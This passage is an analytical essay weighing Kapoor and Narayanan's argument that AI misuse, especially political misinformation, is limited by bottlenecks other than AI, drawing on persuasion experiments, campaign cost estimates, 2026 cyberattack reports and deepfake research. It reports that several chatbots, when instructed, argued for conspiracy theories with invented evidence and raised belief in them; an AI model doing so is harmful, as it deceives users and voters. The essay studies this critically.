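That verdict is premature for persuasion. The donation experiment involved trained people, real money and a large gap, but giving up to £1 to a well-known charity is hardly acting against one's own interest, and Kapoor and Narayanan had discounted a similar test with £20. Their prediction still holds as worded, partly because researchers could not ethically persuade people to seriously harm themselves. Their reason for it looks much weaker, since the AI's effect on opinions was about one and a half times that of elite debaters.

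In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation with AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

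The effect on signing was mainly among people who already supported the cause, while the effect on attitudes was mainly among those who did not. The first finding fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that successful messages work on the in-group, but it also suggests that AI may get sympathisers to act, a possibility their argument neglects. Neither experiment measured voting, but a chatbot could add votes by getting sympathisers to turn out, without changing anyone's mind.

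### Policies and falsehoods

Kapoor and Narayanan have a good reply to most of this evidence. Their claim is about outright false information, and a policy position is neither true nor false. Someone might change their mind about a tax after a good argument and still refuse to believe that an election was stolen.

Simon and Altay suggest that chatbots persuade best when the facts support them, which would make it harder to persuade people of falsehoods. The 2025 experiments offer some support for this. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. But in the study that set AI against expert persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were almost no more likely to feel deceived when more of the claims were inaccurate.

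Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. Each participant then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory.

A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard version did about as well in both directions. But when the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points and still lowered it by about 11. Simon and Altay therefore seem to be right only about chatbots that have to stick to the truth.

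Two other findings make the result less alarming. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. And people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were hardly more willing to post in favour of it; the largest increase for any model, 8.8 percentage points, was not statistically significant. If that holds outside the experiment, people persuaded by a chatbot will do little to spread the falsehood.

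Costello and colleagues deliberately chose undecided people, whose starting belief averaged about 55 out of 100. Political identification did not reliably predict which of them were easier to persuade, but they were not opponents to begin with. The experiments together show that chatbots can change opponents' minds about policies and make undecided people more inclined to believe falsehoods, but not that they can convince firm disbelievers of a falsehood.

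The claim that those disbelievers are extremely hard to convince remains unrefuted, mainly because these experiments did not test it. The qualifier "regardless of AI use" is harder to defend, since conversations with AI persuaded people more than written messages or expert humans did. Dividing people into an in-group and an out-group also leaves out the undecided, whom a campaign has most reason to target.

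### The cost of a persuaded voter

The researchers paid all these participants. A campaign would have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, which is again the problem of reach.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what that would cost. In their experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. Spending $199.74 produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. The calculation is:

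cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share of those people persuaded

The last row below is an additional calculation from their figures.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
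| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.7% | $7 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote. The comparison also favors chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would remain in real life and used the lowest answer, 1%, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, 14%, advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

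It is also hard to get many people to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may be more persuasive, but that would not by itself lead more people to click on the advertisement.

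Campaigns that use chatbots might also lose goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. Respondents considered outreach by chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their autonomy than outreach by a person. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact and thought worse of the organisation responsible. Willingness to take part was the only outcome on which AI did not consistently do worse.

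Respondents knew that the outreach came from AI, which a covert operator would not disclose. Disclosure may not weaken the persuasion itself, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human.

### The chatbots people already use

The cost of recruiting people matters much less for a chatbot that already has users, because nobody has to pay them to start a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of those conversations are about politics.

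So far the main chatbots seem more likely to challenge political falsehoods than to promote them. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, found in 2026 that these chatbots pushed back on election conspiracy theories. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", but the AI summaries at the top of some search results gave more cause for caution.

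Chatbots can resist known propaganda more easily than they can avoid every error. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that researchers at Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave about elections. Such errors can mislead voters but, unlike a deliberate campaign, they do not push everyone towards the same candidate.

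Whether chatbots correct false beliefs or spread them also depends on their instructions. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14 points, which shows that a company can build a model that resists such instructions.

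An outside group can write its own instructions for a model or train a small open one. In the 2025 experiments, a model small enough to run on a laptop was, after training, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the group would have to attract users, at roughly the prices Chen and colleagues estimated. The companies that run the popular chatbots, and any government able to direct those companies, already have users and could change the chatbots' instructions for all of them at once.

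## Using the argument to judge other warnings about AI misuse

Kapoor and Narayanan have used the same reasoning to judge warnings about fraud, hacking, biological weapons and sexual images. In a June 2023 newsletter post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they called an early version a "four-factor test" for deciding which malicious uses deserve most attention. Anyone can apply the six questions below to a claimed misuse of AI. The list is a reconstruction from several of their essays, and they never published it in this form.

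1. Which step limits the harm now?
2. Does AI make that step easier?
3. What would the same act cost without AI?
4. Does the harm depend on reaching many people?
5. What defences exist, and do they also work against the AI version?
6. What misuse has anyone recorded?

### Phishing, cloned voices and intimate images

In their June 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compared disinformation with three other misuses: spear phishing (personalised fraudulent messages that seem to come from a trusted source), voice-cloning scams, and intimate images made without consent. The table organises their reasoning by the questions above.

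| Question | Spear phishing | Voice-cloning scams | Intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting step | Getting past filters and other protections | Sounding like someone the victim knows | Time, money and skill to make the image |
| Does AI help with it? | Slightly, if at all | Yes, with about a minute of recorded speech | Yes, even video now takes only a laptop |
| Cost without AI | A person's time for each message | No earlier tool could do it live | High for images, prohibitive for video |
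| Need for scale | Yes, in their view | No | No |
| Defences | Email filters, browser warnings, operating-system checks | Call filtering and public education | Removal services and some laws, too slow and costly for victims |
| Recorded misuse | None cited beyond research demonstrations | Losses of €220,000 and 21,000 Canadian dollars in two cases | Over 100,000 images in one Telegram group by July 2020 |

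Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models write convincing phishing emails. They argue that for about 15 years, clicking a link has not been enough for an attack to succeed, because browsers and operating systems block much of what follows. Email filters also check the sender and the link or attachment, which better prose doesn't change.

Kapoor and Narayanan took voice cloning and intimate images much more seriously than political misinformation, and complained that the focus on disinformation was drawing attention away from deepfake pornography. So they do not use this argument to dismiss every warning about AI misuse.

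Their answer about scale is doubtful for spear phishing, though, because a spear phisher, like a telephone scammer, may need only one victim, such as an employee who gives away a password. A more important difference between phishing and voice scams is that email providers check messages automatically, while most people cannot check whether a caller's voice is real. If that is why phishing is a minor worry, it will remain one only as long as those checks keep working.

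### Releasing model weights

The reasoning also matters for the debate over open models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model without the developer's supervision. OpenAI withheld the weights of its most capable GPT-2 models in 2019, and one of its main reasons was that people might use them to generate misinformation.

After the LLaMA leak in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote on AI as Normal Technology that if the risk of malicious use was lower than people assumed, this was an argument for releasing model weights. They took no position on open release overall, but warned that companies selling closed models have an interest in exaggerating the danger. They also said it would count against open release if attackers used malware made with language models in real attacks, or if open models enabled more of this than ChatGPT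 already did.

Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a formal method. They assess marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to that already posed by closed models and older technology. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, an analyst describes the threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence of added risk. The analyst then judges how hard it would be to defend against the added risk and states any assumptions and uncertainties.

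Kapoor and Bommasani found that research on several misuses, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. This does not mean the risk is low. A March 2024 newsletter post, *AI safety is not a model property*, reports two firmer results from the same work. The marginal risk of open models was low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and substantial for nonconsensual intimate images.

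In the post, Kapoor and Narayanan also expect little from training models to refuse harmful requests, because the model may not see what makes a request harmful. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never sees. Someone who wants to mislead voters can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan do grant that closed models have one advantage, since the company can monitor how people use them and suspend accounts.

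Kapoor and Narayanan extend this into a general policy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the main defences against misuse must be "downstream" of the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing this means better filters, and for biological weapons it means screening orders for materials. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a "long causal chain" between what AI can do and its effects on society, which gives people many places to intervene. The idea of a limiting step is consistent with this view.

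But the essay's best-known argument, that organisations adopt new technology slowly, does not apply to misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Attackers do not need to retrain staff or satisfy regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan's case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

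### Cyberattacks in 2026

In March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that technical expertise was "not a bottleneck" in cybercrime. If they were right, AI that supplies it should do little to increase cybercrime.

For a while the evidence seemed to support them. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an article for the news site The Record, that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen such a rise since September.

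The NCSC said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. The tools were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This supports what Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about expertise. However, attackers had apparently been short of time. The agency said that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

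Lower cost can therefore increase total harm even when AI adds no new ability. A profit-seeking criminal will attack when

chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attack

The numbers below are invented to show what happens when the cost of an attack falls from $500 to $20.

| Target | Chance of success | Gain | Expected gain | Worth it at $500? | Worth it at $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
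| Large company, good security | 0.1% | $2,000,000 | $2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Small organisation, poor security | 4% | $5,000 | $200 | No | Yes |
| Small organisation, good security | 0.1% | $5,000 | $5 | No | No |

The fall in cost puts poorly protected small organisations at risk, and if there are many of them, total harm rises. The attacks also hardly compete with each other. Breaking into one hospital does not make the next one any safer, whereas extra misinformation competes for readers who may already have as much as they want.

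A later step could still limit the damage. Jenna Burrell, drawing on years of fieldwork, points out that scammers in Nigeria cannot easily transfer money from abroad. Stolen access is worth less to a criminal who struggles to turn it into cash, though that difficulty would not deter a state that wants secrets or disruption.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a good reply to the 2026 attacks, because the NCSC also said that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. In the table's last row, good security makes the small organisation unprofitable to attack even at $20. The reply supports their preferred remedy, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. Many of these organisations had neglected basic precautions for years and had been protected because attackers had better uses for their time. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, likewise blamed vulnerabilities that organisations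 had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Kapoor and Narayanan have become more cautious about cyberattacks. In 2025 they wrote that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour. In their 2026 essay they expect a rougher transition that puts schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

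The attacks also partly meet the condition that Kapoor and Narayanan set in 2023 for evidence against open release. The NCSC attributes the low costs to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to companies' models. Open weights made the attacks easier, but the resale of access suggests that keeping weights secret would not have prevented all of them.

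### How the reasoning can go wrong

The six questions can mislead. People may mistake undetected misuse for no misuse, the limiting step may change as AI improves, and a finding about one harm may not hold for another.

Matthew Salganik, the colleague who asked in 2023 whether malicious use might be harder to detect, compared the problem to counting wildlife. Biologists know that some species are harder to spot, so they give each sighting of those species more weight:

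true number = number recorded ÷ chance of detecting each case

Suppose investigators record 50 harmless uses and 10 malicious ones. If they detect half of the harmless uses but only a tenth of the malicious ones, there are 100 of each. Nobody knows the detection rates for AI misuse, so nobody can make this correction.

Kapoor and Narayanan told Salganik that software could spot machine-written text in bulk. Three months later, in their June 2023 essay, they noted that OpenAI's own detector missed about three-quarters of AI-generated text. The two statements are compatible, since an unreliable detector can still reveal a pattern across thousands of posts. But investigators first need access to the right posts, and a text detector doesn't help with phone scams or computer break-ins. Current attack tools are easy to notice because they generate so much activity, but the NCSC warns that future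 ones may be stealthier.

The limiting step is also hard to identify. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan suggested that spammers struggle mainly to find the few people who will fall for a scam. They cited a paper by Cormac Herley, who argued that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible reply. Burrell objected that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this as a compelling reason not to rely on the paper for Nigerian scams. They deserve credit for publishing the correction, but it shows that a neat theory about a limiting step can easily be wrong.

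Even a correct answer can become outdated. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, which may well have been right about the models of that time. By November 2026, Horne was describing major companies that fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and he said AI was helping people find them faster than ever. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan also sensibly recommended in 2024 that outside experts build the strongest attacks they can, so that defenders get early warning. One of their examples was a bot that could hold a persuasive political conversation over a long period.

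Kapoor and Narayanan and some of their readers have applied the finding too broadly. Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* presented the 78 cases as a lesson for "artificial intelligence pessimists", although the cases have no bearing on most of what they fear. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 guide lists "AI being used to manipulate elections" among widely predicted risks that have not materialised, but manipulation is much broader than the outright false information they studied. It would include a chatbot that changes voters' minds about policy, as chatbots have done in experiments.

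The questions also leave out how bad a single success would be, which matters most for biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the relevant information is already available and that the hard parts are obtaining materials and equipment and doing the laboratory work. They may be right, but AI could come to help with those parts too, and being wrong about this would do far more harm than being wrong about election deepfakes. They still want governments to improve the screening of synthetic biology orders and track access to dangerous materials now.

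### Repairing institutions instead of restricting AI content

In their 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan favour repairing institutions over restricting AI content as a response to political misinformation. They complain that nearly all efforts so far have tried to cut the supply of falsehoods and left demand unchanged. They trace the problem to political polarisation, which has increased mistrust of the media, and to two decades of falling revenue for journalism. They agree with the historian Sam Lebovic that improving what people read and see is part of the larger task of strengthening democracy.

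The essay contains no plan for doing this, though their 2023 essay was more practical. They thought watermarks (hidden marks in AI output) would fail because malicious users can remove them or use a model that adds none. They proposed instead that platforms and fact-checkers share digital fingerprints of known deceptive media, so that a fake labelled on one platform can be recognised on others. This would help against fakes made with simple editing as well as deepfakes, but it still addresses only the supply of misinformation.

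Repairing institutions is slow, and it also depends on governments that Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect to act quickly. Writing about AI risks more generally in 2026, they called the US government's record on this kind of work "underwhelming". Someone who accepts their diagnosis could still support a modest restriction on AI content if it imposes little burden and the better remedy is decades away.

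Cavedon-Taylor (2025), a philosopher at the Open University, raises a deeper objection in *Deepfakes and Democracy*. He agrees that deepfakes have not disrupted elections, but he thinks this is because politics is so full of spin and lies that voters take little of what they see seriously, which gives forgers little reason to bother. He doesn't blame poor quality, since a cloned voice had already tricked an employee into transferring $243,000 in 2019.

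If reforms made politicians honest, voters would probably come to trust political information more, and a realistic video of a candidate committing a crime would look like important evidence. Forgers would then have more to gain. Cavedon-Taylor calls this a catch-22 because a democracy can either tolerate dishonest politics or clean it up and leave voters more exposed to deepfakes.

He says only that this could happen, and he treats it as one reason against reform that other reasons may outweigh. Reformers might reply that they could tackle deepfakes at the same time. *Deepfakes and Democracy* answers that the two problems need different solutions, because politicians, unlike anonymous forgers abroad, have duties to voters. Identifying a fake may also fail to undo the harm, since viewers can still associate a politician with a disgusting act after learning that it never happened.

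The objection exposes a tension in Kapoor and Narayanan's position, which relies on people being extremely hard to convince of falsehoods that go against their views. A voter who ignores fake evidence against a favourite candidate will often ignore real evidence too. Reforms that made voters more open to real evidence would remove some of their protection against fakes.

The objection is weaker against better journalism than against more honest politicians. Cavedon-Taylor assumes that trust in politicians would spread to videos of unknown origin, whereas good reporting helps people tell which videos deserve trust. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) offers some evidence from an experiment with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact checks reduced the damage.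 Outside an experiment, a newspaper would also have to get its fact check to the people who saw the fake.
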